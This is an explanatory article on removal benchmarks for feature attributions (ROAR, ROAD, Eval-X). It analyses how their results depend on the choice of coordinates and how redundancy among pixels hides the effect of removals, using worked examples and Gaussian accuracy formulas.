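# Pixel removal as a test of feature attributions: its dependence on coordinates, and when it cannot tell good attributions from bad

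## What is tested when pixels are removed and a model is retrained?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model's output for a particular input by scoring each feature for its part in producing that output. The features are pixels if the input is an image and columns if it is a table. Researchers usually display the scores for an image as a heatmap over the picture, and they use them to look for faults, such as a bird classifier that depends more on the branch than on the bird.

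Attribution methods often disagree about the same image, and there is no ground truth to show which is right. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) noted in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. Researchers therefore commonly use removal benchmarks, which replace the pixels that a method ranks highest and measure how far accuracy falls. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, argue that these tests can fail to tell good attributions from bad because they work pixel by pixel. Judging that argument requires knowing fairly exactly what the tests do to an image and what their scores measure.

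### Attributions and the space they live in

Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the pixel values of an image and f(x) the score a model gives to one class. Four attribution methods come up repeatedly.

- The input gradient is the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ for each pixel, that is, how fast the class score changes when pixel i alone changes slightly.
- Gradient × Input multiplies each of those derivatives by the pixel's own value. A pixel with value zero therefore scores zero, however sensitive the model is to it.
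- Integrated Gradients starts from a reference image, often plain black, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the actual image. It then multiplies each average by the difference between the two images at that pixel.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image several times, computes an attribution for each noisy copy and averages the results.

A two-pixel linear model shows how sensitivity and contribution can rank pixels differently. Let f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ and take the image (1, 3). The input gradient is (2, 1), and SmoothGrad gives the same result because the gradient of a linear model is constant. Gradient × Input gives (2, 3), as does Integrated Gradients with a black reference. The first two methods rank pixel 1 highest, and the other two rank pixel 2 highest. Both rankings are correct, since the gradient measures sensitivity and the product measures contribution.

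In every case the output is an attribution vector with one number per pixel. It has the same length as the image, so it lies in the same space. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space with 784 axes. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so it needs three times as many axes. A dataset is a set of such points, and a classifier divides the space into regions, one for each label. The pixel basis is the coordinate system in which each axis is the value of one pixel.

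Removing a pixel sets one coordinate of the image to a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged, so the image moves parallel to one axis. Removing a second pixel moves it parallel to another. The attribution vector usually points somewhere between the axes, but a removal benchmark never moves an image along that vector. It uses only the order of the scores. For example, attributions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.5) point in different directions, but pixel 1 is removed first in both cases.

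### Remove and Retrain

Hooker and colleagues named their benchmark ROAR, for Remove and Retrain. It runs as follows.

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Compute an attribution vector for every image, in the training set and in the test set.
3. Choose a fraction of pixels to remove. For each image, write down a mask M, a list with a 1 for every pixel in the top-scored fraction and a 0 for every other pixel.
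4. Replace the masked pixels with a fixed value.
5. Train a new classifier from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
6. Repeat for larger fractions and for the other attribution methods.

The method whose removals bring accuracy down fastest gets the best score. Park and colleagues write the fourth step as

x̃ = (1 − M) ⊙ x,

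where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Take an image (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) with attribution scores (0.1, 0.9, 0.4). Removing one pixel means M = (0, 1, 0), and x̃ = (0.8, 0, 0.5). The formula fills with zero. The original study filled with the mean of each colour channel, which adds a term M ⊙ c for the fill values c and changes nothing in the geometry: the point still slides along pixel axes, to a different stopping place. Each image has its own mask, so one photograph may lose its centre and the next a corner.

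Step 5 takes the most computation, and older deletion tests, often called pixel flipping, skip it. They have the original model classify the damaged images. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) describes the two usual versions. Removing the most influential pixels first should make the model's confidence drop sharply early on, while removing the least influential first should keep it high for a long time.

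A photograph with flat grey holes resembles nothing in the training data, so a model may fail on it because the missing pixels mattered or merely because the picture is unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues measured the second effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their network classified 76.68% of intact test images correctly, but only 0.5% after they removed 90% of the pixels at random. A new network, trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing, reached 63.53%, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy was not due to lost information.

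Tests without retraining have a further problem, which is that their results can depend on what fills the removed pixels. Blücher and colleagues ranked three attribution methods by removing the most influential regions first. Integrated Gradients ranked first when the fill came from random training images and last when it came from a diffusion model, a generative network that can fill in plausible content.

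Retraining has a drawback besides computing time, as a small artificial dataset in the ROAR study shows. Each data point has 16 coordinates. Only four carry information about the label, and all 16 share a common source of noise. The coordinates were removed in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell almost at once, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed flat until 75% of the coordinates were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

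Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, and it is one if the goal is to measure where the label information sits. But the original model did use the 12 coordinates. In data built this way, a least-squares fit generally gives them nonzero weights because they help cancel the shared noise, and the fitted model becomes less accurate when they are removed. A retrained model learns to cancel the noise with the remaining coordinates. ROAR therefore measures what information remains for a new model to learn from, which can differ from what the original model relied on. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they score is not the one that produced the attributions, but argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original model.

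### Two variants: ROAD and Eval-X

Two later benchmarks still remove pixels but change the rest of the procedure. Both address the concern that a retrained network can predict the label from the shape of the mask.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) proposed ROAD (Remove and Debias) in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. ROAD replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When some neighbours are also missing, it finds all the missing values by solving a system of linear equations, which is fast. It then adds a little random noise to keep a network from recognising the exact averages. The filled images look natural enough for the original model to classify, so ROAD skips retraining.

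On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods with and without retraining. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.84 with the interpolated fill and 0.15 with a fixed fill, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. Scoring one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR. Park and colleagues retrain even when they use ROAD's fill, so their ROAD results come from a different procedure.

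*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduces Eval-X, which trains a single evaluator network on images in which each pixel is kept or replaced with a special mask value by coin toss. The coin tosses do not depend on the image, so the masks used in training contain no information about the label. Ideally, the evaluator learns the probability of each label given any subset of the pixels, and it can then score the masked images of every attribution method.

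| Test | What replaces a removed pixel | Which model the test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | Varies: mean colour, other images, inpainting | The original model |
| ROAR | A fixed value | A new model for each method and each fraction |
| ROAD | A noisy average of the neighbours | The original model |
| Eval-X | A mask value | One evaluator trained on random masks |

All of these tests alter the masked coordinates and leave the others unchanged. An objection to working along pixel axes therefore applies to all of them, whether or not the model is retrained.

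### What the ROAR study found

Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR on three image collections: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for every combination of method and fraction, using ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. As controls, they added two rankings that do not use the model, one random and one from a Sobel filter, which marks edges in the picture.

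The study tested three basic methods: the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. It also combined each method with SmoothGrad and two of its variants. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy estimate before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy estimates instead of their mean. The table gives some of the ImageNet accuracies after retraining, in per cent. A lower accuracy counts in the attribution's favour.

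| Ranking that chose the pixels | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Sobel filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Input gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backprop | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on the gradient | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad on the gradient | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |

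At 90% removal, all three basic methods do worse than random selection. The study's main finding was that only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared beat the random ranking, but its detailed results show that some other methods also beat it, by smaller margins. Ordinary SmoothGrad applied to Guided Backprop beats random removal at 10% and 30%, and Guided Backprop alone does so narrowly at 10%. Squaring a single estimate, without averaging, also lifts each basic method slightly above random. Squaring discards the sign, so a pixel that counts strongly against the predicted class moves from the bottom of the ranking to near the top.

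Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two winning methods, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, tend to delete whole objects, while the others delete pixels scattered more widely. They left it to later work to explain why these two methods do so well.

### Accuracy as a stand-in for information

The use of retrained accuracy is based on mutual information, a quantity from information theory. The mutual information between an image and its label is how much seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the label. For a damaged image x̃ and label C, it is I(x̃; C) = H(C) − H(C | x̃), where H(C) is the uncertainty before seeing the image and H(C | x̃) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. For two equally common classes, H(C) is one bit, so the mutual information is one bit if the damaged image determines the label and zero if it gives no information about it.

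Rong and colleagues use this quantity to analyse ROAR. A good attribution picks out the pixels that carry the label, so removing them should leave little mutual information. Nobody can compute this quantity directly for images with thousands of coordinates, but it limits how accurate any classifier can be, and the accuracy of a newly trained network serves as a proxy.

The limits are fairly loose in the middle of the range. If half of the images reveal their class perfectly and the other half reveal nothing, the mutual information is half a bit and the best classifier is right 75% of the time. If every image instead indicates the correct class with 89% reliability, the mutual information is again about half a bit, but the best classifier is right 89% of the time. Two attributions could therefore leave equal amounts of information behind and still get clearly different scores.

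A trained network may also be less accurate than the best possible classifier. High accuracy after removal is therefore good evidence that label information remains, but low accuracy is weaker evidence that it is gone. Accuracy is even less closely tied to the remaining information in ROAD, which does no retraining, because the original model can fail to use information that a new model would use.

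### What a useful benchmark has to do

A benchmark for attributions has to give better attributions better scores. Its ability to do so is its separating power, and a test can lack this even if it runs without errors. Hooker and colleagues found an example when they reversed ROAR, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest. Accuracies after retraining were within a narrow range for nearly every method, and they judged this version much worse than the original at telling methods apart.

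The second requirement is a comparison with the fall in accuracy when the same number of pixels is removed at random. Without it, a fall of ten points means little. If removing the pixels a method ranks highest lowers accuracy about as much as random removal, the method's attributions may be poor, or the remaining pixels may contain the same information, so that no ranking could lower accuracy much at that fraction.

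The second explanation cannot fully account for the ImageNet results, because accuracy fell to about 10% when VarGrad was used to choose which 90% of pixels to remove, but only to about 67% when the plain gradient was used. ROAR therefore does distinguish some attributions on some data. Anyone claiming that pixel removal cannot tell attributions apart has to specify which data and attributions they mean.

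Removal tests remain a large part of the field. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) collected 362 publications that proposed automatic ways of scoring explanations and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. Removal guided by the attribution, a group that includes both ROAD and Eval-X, has 75 publications. Only comparison with annotated or artificially constructed answers has more, at 119. Retraining tests have ten, of which three are ROAR and close variants and seven train a new model on just the features that the explanation selected. These counts cover papers that introduced or modified a test, from a search that ended in January 2025, and are a poor guide to how often each test is used.

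The review recommends using complementary tests and comparing results with naive or random baselines, since few of the tests have a threshold for a good result. It treats retraining as a way to compare attribution methods in general rather than to assess the explanation of a single image, because the score is averaged over a whole dataset. It also warns that redundant features can hide the effect of a removal, and that retraining can change the model in ways the experimenter does not control.

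## Why can the result change when only the coordinates change?

An image can be described in ways other than by its pixel values. For two neighbouring pixels, one could record their average brightness and the difference between them. Each version can be computed from the other, so both contain the same information. But a benchmark that blanks the top-scored entries would alter the image differently in each version, and it could give the same attribution a good score in one and a bad score in the other. Park and colleagues show this with a model small enough to solve by hand.

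### One example per class

The model has only two data points, a with label 0 and b with label 1. Their difference, dx = a − b, has one entry per pixel. Park and colleagues assume that the retrained classifier confuses the two points only when they differ by less than a small threshold ε in every coordinate. They call a coordinate relevant if the points differ by more than ε in it.

One relevant coordinate is enough to tell the two images apart. Removing a pixel from both images sets their difference at that pixel to zero, but accuracy stays perfect until no relevant coordinate remains.

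Suppose now that the attribution is ideal, meaning it equals dx for both images. Both images then lose the same pixels, starting with the largest difference, and the number of removals before accuracy drops equals the number of relevant coordinates. That number depends on the axes. We can always rotate the axes so that one of them points along dx, which makes the difference (d, 0, …, 0), where d is the distance between the images. Removing that one coordinate then makes the two images identical. Park and colleagues call this dependence on coordinates the first pitfall of ROAR.

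A four-pixel example shows how large the effect can be. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from their paper. Take a = (3, 1, 2, 2), b = (2, 0, 1, 1) and ε = 0.5, so that dx = (1, 1, 1, 1) and all four pixels are relevant. Then describe the same two images by four other numbers:

- y₁ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2
- y₂ = (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/2
- y₃ = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)/2
- y₄ = (x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄)/2

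This is a rotation, meaning a change to another set of perpendicular axes. The first image becomes (4, 0, 1, 1) and the second becomes (2, 0, 1, 1), so their difference is (2, 0, 0, 0).

| Coordinates removed | Difference left in pixel axes | Difference left in rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
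| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

If a benchmark measured accuracy at 25, 50 and 75% removal, accuracy would be 100% at all three steps in the pixel axes and at chance level at all three in the rotated axes. The attribution is the same vector in both cases, and it is the best one available.

Changing the axes does not change the data. The two images are a distance of 2 apart in either set of axes, and the best possible classifier before removal is equally accurate in both. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) proves that the lowest achievable error stays the same under any invertible transformation of the inputs, not just rotations. A trained network's error can still change, because procedures that estimate a model from data can produce a different predictor after the inputs have been re-expressed, as *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining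 tree-based models* (2021) points out. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels, so it would probably do worse on scrambled coordinates even though they contain the same information.

The result can change because removing a coordinate affects the image differently in each coordinate system. Blanking y₁ and converting back to pixels subtracts an image's average brightness from each of its pixels, so both images become (1, −1, 0, 0). Blanking x₁ sets one pixel to zero and leaves the other three unchanged. The counts of one and four are therefore counts of different operations, and the choice of axes determines which operation the benchmark performs.

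The two-point model's error rule also depends on the axes, which is a weakness. If dx were (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) in pixel axes, the classifier would confuse the intact images. In the rotated axes the difference would be (0.8, 0, 0, 0), and the classifier would tell them apart. We can fix this by making the classifier fail when the straight-line distance between the points falls below ε, because rotation doesn't change that distance. In the four-pixel example, removing the pixels one at a time reduces the distance from 2 to 1.73, 1.41, 1 and finally 0, so pixel axes still need four removals and the rotated axes need one. The dependence therefore comes from both the removal step and the error rule.

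### Changes that removal respects

Some changes of coordinates don't affect the best achievable accuracy after removal. The accuracy stays the same if removing pixels and then converting to the new coordinates gives the same data as converting first and then removing. The results below follow from the replacement formula, with the masks held fixed.

Reordering the pixels does not change the result, because the scores and the mask are reordered with the values. Rescaling each pixel about its fill value does not change it either. If a pixel with value x and fill c is converted to c + s(x − c) for some nonzero s, removing it sets it to c both before and after the conversion.

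The benchmark's overall result may still change under a rescaling, because the attribution determines which pixels to remove. The earlier linear model f = 2x₁ + x₂ has input gradient (2, 1). Recording pixel 1 in units that make its values ten times as large changes the same model's gradient to (0.2, 1), which reverses the ranking of the two pixels. Gradient × Input keeps the same ranking, because the tenfold increase in the value cancels the tenfold decrease in the derivative.

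Adding a constant to all the data while the fill stays at zero can change which differences between images remain after removal. Suppose pixel 1 is 3 in one image, where it is removed, and 0 in another, where it is kept. After removal, both images have a 0 there. If we first add 1 to every value, the removed pixel still becomes 0 but the kept one is now 1, so the images differ at that pixel. For white digits on a black background, a fill of zero paints removed pixels black if the values run from 0 to 1 and white if they run from −1 to 0, so the images look quite different even though the same pixels were removed. Filling with the mean of the data avoids this if the constant is the same everywhere, because the mean shifts by the same amount. It does not help if the constant varies from pixel to pixel and the fill is one mean for a whole colour channel.

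Removal generally has a different effect when the new coordinates mix pixels, as in the rotation above. Mixing values is safe only within a group that the benchmark always removes together. For example, converting each pixel's red, green and blue values to brightness and two colour differences doesn't change the result if the test blanks all three values at once and also converts the fill colour.

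Researchers do not normally rotate photographs before they run ROAR, so results for images at least share one basis. Park and colleagues describe the dependence on coordinates as a theoretical issue, and expect more trouble in practice from ROAR's inability to distinguish attributions that differ only on the relevant coordinates. In tables, though, the choice of columns is often conventional. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use a dataset of 442 diabetes patients in which one of the ten columns is body mass index, a combination of weight and height. If the table listed weight and height instead, a removal test might have to delete two columns to erase the information it can now erase by deleting one.

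### ROAD and Eval-X

Park and colleagues argue that the two later benchmarks have the same problem. For ROAD, they repeat the two-point argument that, when the attribution equals dx, one removal is enough in axes aligned with dx, but many may be needed in pixel axes.

ROAD's fill can sharpen the contrast between the two coordinate systems. If the four pixels of the example form a two-by-two image and three of them are removed, the two images still differ by 1 at the surviving pixel. ROAD fills the other three with neighbour averages whose weights sum to one, so the difference is again (1, 1, 1, 1), apart from the small added noise. In the rotated axes, ROAD would replace y₁ with an average of coordinates in which the images agree, and the difference would vanish at the first removal.

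Calling y₂ a neighbour of y₁ is artificial, because ROAD assumes an image in which nearby pixels resemble each other. Rong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbours on CIFAR-10 and 0.82 between diagonal ones. Shuffling the pixels would destroy that resemblance, so ROAD is sensitive even to reordering the pixels, which does not affect ROAR's fixed fill.

Park and colleagues argue that, with unlimited training, Eval-X would encounter every possible mask, including all those that ROAR produces, so it would be a good substitute for ROAR's retrained network and would have the same faults. The two are not exactly equivalent, because only the retrained network can learn to infer the label from the mask, but the conclusion holds without exact equivalence. If Eval-X hides three pixels of the four-pixel example, the fourth still differs by 1, and a well-trained evaluator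 can use that difference. If it hides y₁ in the rotated axes, the remaining numbers are identical, so no evaluator could do better than guessing.

Eval-X has an advantage under shifts. Jethani and colleagues choose a mask marker outside the range of real feature values, so a hidden pixel is always distinguishable from a black one. Any one-to-one recoding of a single pixel's values therefore doesn't change the available information. The table compares the three replacement rules on this basis. Its entries follow from the rules and are not experimental results.

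| Change of coordinates | ROAR, fixed fill | ROAD | Eval-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the pixels | Respected | Not respected | Respected |
| Rescale each pixel by its own factor about the fill | Respected | Not respected | Respected |
| Add one constant to every pixel | Only if the fill moves too | Respected | Respected |
| Mix pixels, as a rotation does | Not respected | Not respected | Not respected |

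Park and colleagues say they verified the pitfalls only in the simplest scenario and leave the general case to future work. This limitation matters less for the first pitfall than it may seem, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of invariance. But an example with two points cannot show how much the choice of axes matters for thousands of images, each with its own mask.

### Attributions that depend on the axes

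The attribution may also change with the coordinates. For f = x₁ + x₂ at the point (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference point, Integrated Gradients gives (3, 1) because both partial derivatives are 1 everywhere.

Turning the axes by 45° gives the new coordinates u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and w = (x₂ − x₁)/√2, which put the point at about (2.83, −1.41). The function becomes √2·u, which does not depend on w, so Integrated Gradients gives √2 × 2.83 = 4 for u and 0 for w. Converting (4, 0) back to the original axes as a vector gives about (2.83, 2.83). The function, the point and the reference have not changed, but the first calculation gives pixel 1 three times as much attribution as pixel 2, while the second gives them equal amounts. This calculation is also an illustration, not a published result.

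Both calculations preserve the total effect on the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, calls this property completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference point. Here that difference is 4, and both 3 + 1 and 4 + 0 equal it. The attributions add up to this difference only in the axes in which they were computed. Converted to the other axes, 4 and 0 become 2.83 and 2.83, which add up to about 5.66.

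The input gradient, by contrast, is the same vector in both sets of axes. It is (1, 1) in the original axes and (√2, 0) in the rotated ones, and rotating (√2, 0) back gives (1, 1). Integrated Gradients loses this property because it multiplies each coordinate of the averaged gradient by the same coordinate of the displacement from the reference.

Choosing another method may not help, because three common requirements determine the attributions in this example. The requirements are completeness, zero attribution for any feature the function ignores, and that the attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of their separate attributions. In the original axes, the function x₁ must get (3, 0) and the function x₂ must get (0, 1), so their sum must get (3, 1). In the rotated axes, the function ignores w, so u must get the whole 4. Any method that meets all three requirements in every set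 of axes therefore has the same dependence as Integrated Gradients. One such method is the Baseline Shapley method of Sundararajan and Najmi, which switches features from their reference values to their actual values in every possible order and averages the effect of each switch.

Researchers disagree about whether (3, 1) is the right answer for this function. Proportionality, which Sundararajan and Najmi list as a desirable property, supports (3, 1). It requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when a function depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses the same function to illustrate a different property, which it calls strong symmetry. This requires features that affect the function in the same way to get equal attributions at every input. Integrated Gradients violates strong symmetry at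 (3, 1), while the input gradient satisfies it.

### Published results on shifts and rescaling

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) had already established part of this for a simpler change, adding a constant to every input, in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They took a network for handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and built a second one for values from −1 to 0. The second network had the same weights, and its first-layer offsets cancelled the shift exactly, so both networks gave the same output for every digit. They argued that a reliable method should therefore produce the same heatmap for both, and they called this requirement input invariance.

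Input gradients met this requirement, but Gradient × Input did not. In the linear example, if we subtract 1 from both coordinates and add 2 to the function to compensate, the point becomes (2, 0) and the output is still 4, but Gradient × Input gives (2, 0) instead of (3, 1). Integrated Gradients passed with an all-black reference, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the data, but failed with a reference fixed at zero. When Kindermans and colleagues added a chequered pattern instead of a uniform constant, Integrated Gradients failed with the black reference too. They also showed that one can choose the added constant so that a hand-drawn cat appears in the Gradient × Input heatmap of a digit.

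The attribution's reference point and the benchmark's fill value have roughly the same role, which is to define what it means for a pixel to be absent. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) warns that choosing the two separately can bias an evaluation. A shift in coordinates can make them differ even if they were equal before. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier findings that switching from a zero reference to a mean reference can reverse the sign of Integrated Gradients scores for most features. It treats this as a consequence of asking different questions, not as a failure of the method.

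For changes of units there is a positive result. Sundararajan and Najmi require that an attribution stay the same whether a temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and they show that Integrated Gradients satisfies this. The condition, affine scale invariance, had appeared in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, write it as

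A(x, x′, F) = A(T(x), T(x′), F∘T⁻¹),

where A is the attribution, F the function, x the input and x′ the reference point. The map T replaces a single coordinate xᵢ with cxᵢ + d, where c is not zero, and leaves the others alone. The formula applies T to the reference point as well, which is why there is no conflict with the failures that Kindermans and colleagues found: those occurred when the reference did not follow the data.

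Shapley values, which divide a total among features by averaging over the orders in which the features could be added, have a stronger invariance. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) shows that applying any invertible transformation to each variable separately leaves each variable's importance unchanged, at least when importance means the share of the output's variance that a variable explains. But all of these invariances apply to changes that transform each coordinate separately. A rotation mixes the coordinates, and the 45° example shows that a method with affine scale invariance can still give a different result after one.

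This also affects the first pitfall. Park and colleagues assume that the attribution rotates with the data, so that it becomes (1, 0, …, 0) in the aligned axes. That is true of the input gradient but not, in general, of Integrated Gradients. For Integrated Gradients, a change of axes can alter both the removal and the attribution vector that guides it. The conclusion still holds in the four-pixel example. If f is the sum of the pixels and the reference is zero, Integrated Gradients gives (3, 1, 2, 2) for the first image and (2, 0, 1, 1) for the second, and ROAR still needs four removals. In the rotated axes f equals 2y₁, so all of the attribution falls on y₁ and one removal is enough. Even a test that did not itself depend on the axes could score Integrated Gradients differently in different coordinates, because it would start from a different attribution vector.

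## When are the classes still separable after pixels are removed?

The two-point model has one image per class and no noise, so its classifier is either perfect or no better than chance. Real classes overlap, and removing pixels can lower accuracy without reducing it to chance. The simplest model with this behavior has two equally common classes whose images follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with different means and the same spread. An exact formula gives the best accuracy any classifier could reach on these classes after a removal.

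### The formula

Suppose the benchmark removes the same pixels from every image and leaves a set S in place. The best accuracy is then

Φ(½ √(δ_Sᵀ Σ_SS⁻¹ δ_S)).

- δ is the difference between the two class means, with one entry per pixel, and δ_S contains only the entries for the pixels in S.
- Σ is the covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds each pixel's variance within a class, and its other entries record how pairs of pixels vary together. Σ_SS contains only the rows and columns for S.
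- The superscript −1 marks the matrix inverse, which here plays the part of dividing by the noise. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the whole product is a single number.
- Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.98.

The square root, D, is the Mahalanobis distance between the class means, which measures how far apart they are in units of noise. With a single pixel, D is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation, so a difference of 2 with unit noise gives D = 2 and an accuracy of Φ(1), or 0.84.

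The removed pixels have the same value in every image, so they carry no information, and the kept pixels are still Gaussian. The best classifier picks the class under which the kept values are more probable. Because the two classes have the same covariance, the squared terms cancel when we compare the log probabilities, leaving a weighted sum of the kept pixels with weights w = Σ_SS⁻¹δ_S. The class means of this sum differ by wᵀδ_S = D². Its variance within each class is wᵀΣ_SS w = D², so its standard deviation is D. The cut-off is halfway between the means, so it is D²/2, or D/2 standard deviations, from each. An image therefore falls on the correct side with probability Φ(D/2).

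This is a standard result in discriminant analysis. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (Fan, Feng and Tong, 2010) states it for all the variables and for a chosen subset. The paper works with half the mean difference, so the factor ½ does not appear in its version. Its ROAD is a classifier, unrelated to the benchmark of the same name. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) gives the corresponding error rate, Φ(−D/2), and warns that a distance estimated from data tends to be too large, so the predicted error tends to be too low.

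### What one removal costs

Removing a pixel can never increase D. It lowers D² by (d − d̂)²/v, where d is the removed pixel's class difference, d̂ is the difference that the best linear prediction from the remaining pixels gives, and v is the variance that prediction leaves unexplained. D therefore stays the same if the remaining pixels predict the whole difference.

Correlation alone does not make a pixel redundant. For two pixels with class differences 2 and 1, unit variance and correlation ρ, the two-variable formula of Fan and colleagues gives D² = (5 − 4ρ)/(1 − ρ²). The best accuracy with both pixels is 0.87 at ρ = 0, 0.84 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.91 at ρ = 0.9. Removing the weaker pixel leaves 0.84 in every case, so removal lowers accuracy except at ρ = 0.5, where the weaker pixel's class difference is exactly what its correlation with the stronger pixel predicts. At ρ = 0.9 the pixels share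 most of their noise but differ in signal, so a classifier can improve its accuracy by subtracting one from the other.

A pixel's value therefore depends on which other pixels remain, and the best set of a given size may not be made up of the individually best pixels. Fan and colleagues note that searching for this set is intractable (NP-hard), so nobody can check a removal order for a real image against the ideal one.

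### Redundancy among 64 pixels

Suppose there are 64 pixels, each with a mean difference of 2 and unit variance, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. If k pixels remain, the formula reduces to D² = 4k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), which depends on how many pixels remain but not on which ones.

| Pixels kept | Share removed | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
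| 32 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 91% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Accuracy barely changes until more than 90% of the pixels are gone, but the reason differs between columns. When the pixels are uncorrelated, going from 64 pixels to 6 reduces D from 16 to 4.9, but accuracy hardly falls because it is still close to its ceiling. At ρ = 0.5, the same cut only reduces D from 2.8 to 2.6. The pixels share half their noise variance, and averaging cannot remove shared noise, so even an unlimited number of pixels would only bring accuracy to 0.92.

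The flat curve also depends on the axes. As in the four-pixel example, a rotation can put the whole mean difference into one coordinate. The noise in that coordinate is uncorrelated with the noise in the others, so removing it lowers accuracy to 0.50 in every column.

A similar result holds without the Gaussian assumption. *A primer on linear classification with missing data* (Reyero Lobo, Ayme and colleagues, 2024) considers two classes inside separate balls with random radii, and studies the probability that the balls remain separate after some coordinates go missing. If one coordinate is always missing, this probability is at least one minus that coordinate's share of the squared distance between the centres. This lower bound is about 98% if the centres differ equally in 64 coordinates, and zero if they differ only in the missing one.

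### The caveat in the ROAR study

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy under ROAR might not fall until every variable in a fully redundant set has been removed. They therefore measure accuracy at several removal levels and look for a sharp drop, which they expect to be easy to see.

That works if the test removes the whole redundant set. Suppose only 32 of the 64 pixels carry the class difference, with ρ = 0.5 among them, and the other 32 are independent noise. One attribution ranks the informative pixels first and another ranks them last. After 30% removal, the best accuracies are 0.914 and 0.918, a gap that few experiments would detect. After 50%, they are 0.50 and 0.92. But if all 64 pixels are informative, as in the table, accuracy doesn't drop until after 90% removal, where the ROAR experiments stop.

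Redundancy can also make the test penalise an attribution that is correct about the model. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* points out that a trained model need not use every informative feature, and that the ones it ignores get low scores and so are not removed. Suppose a model uses only 6 of the 64 pixels at ρ = 0.5. A perfect attribution ranks those six first, but removing them lowers the best achievable accuracy by less than 0.02 percentage points, because the other 58 pixels contain nearly the same information. Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores does not solve this, because unused pixels still score near zero.

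Tabular data allow a fairly direct check, because an experimenter can delete a column from every row, as the formula assumes. Salih (2025), in *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features*, repeatedly deleted the column ranked highest by SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values, and refitted the model each time. One dataset had 30,000 simulated rows and 20 columns, 15 of them informative. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.7899 both at the start and after two deletions, then fell to 0.7539 after the third. The software that generated the data adds, by default, two columns that are exact linear combinations of informative ones. If Salih kept that setting, the first two deletions should not have lowered the score.

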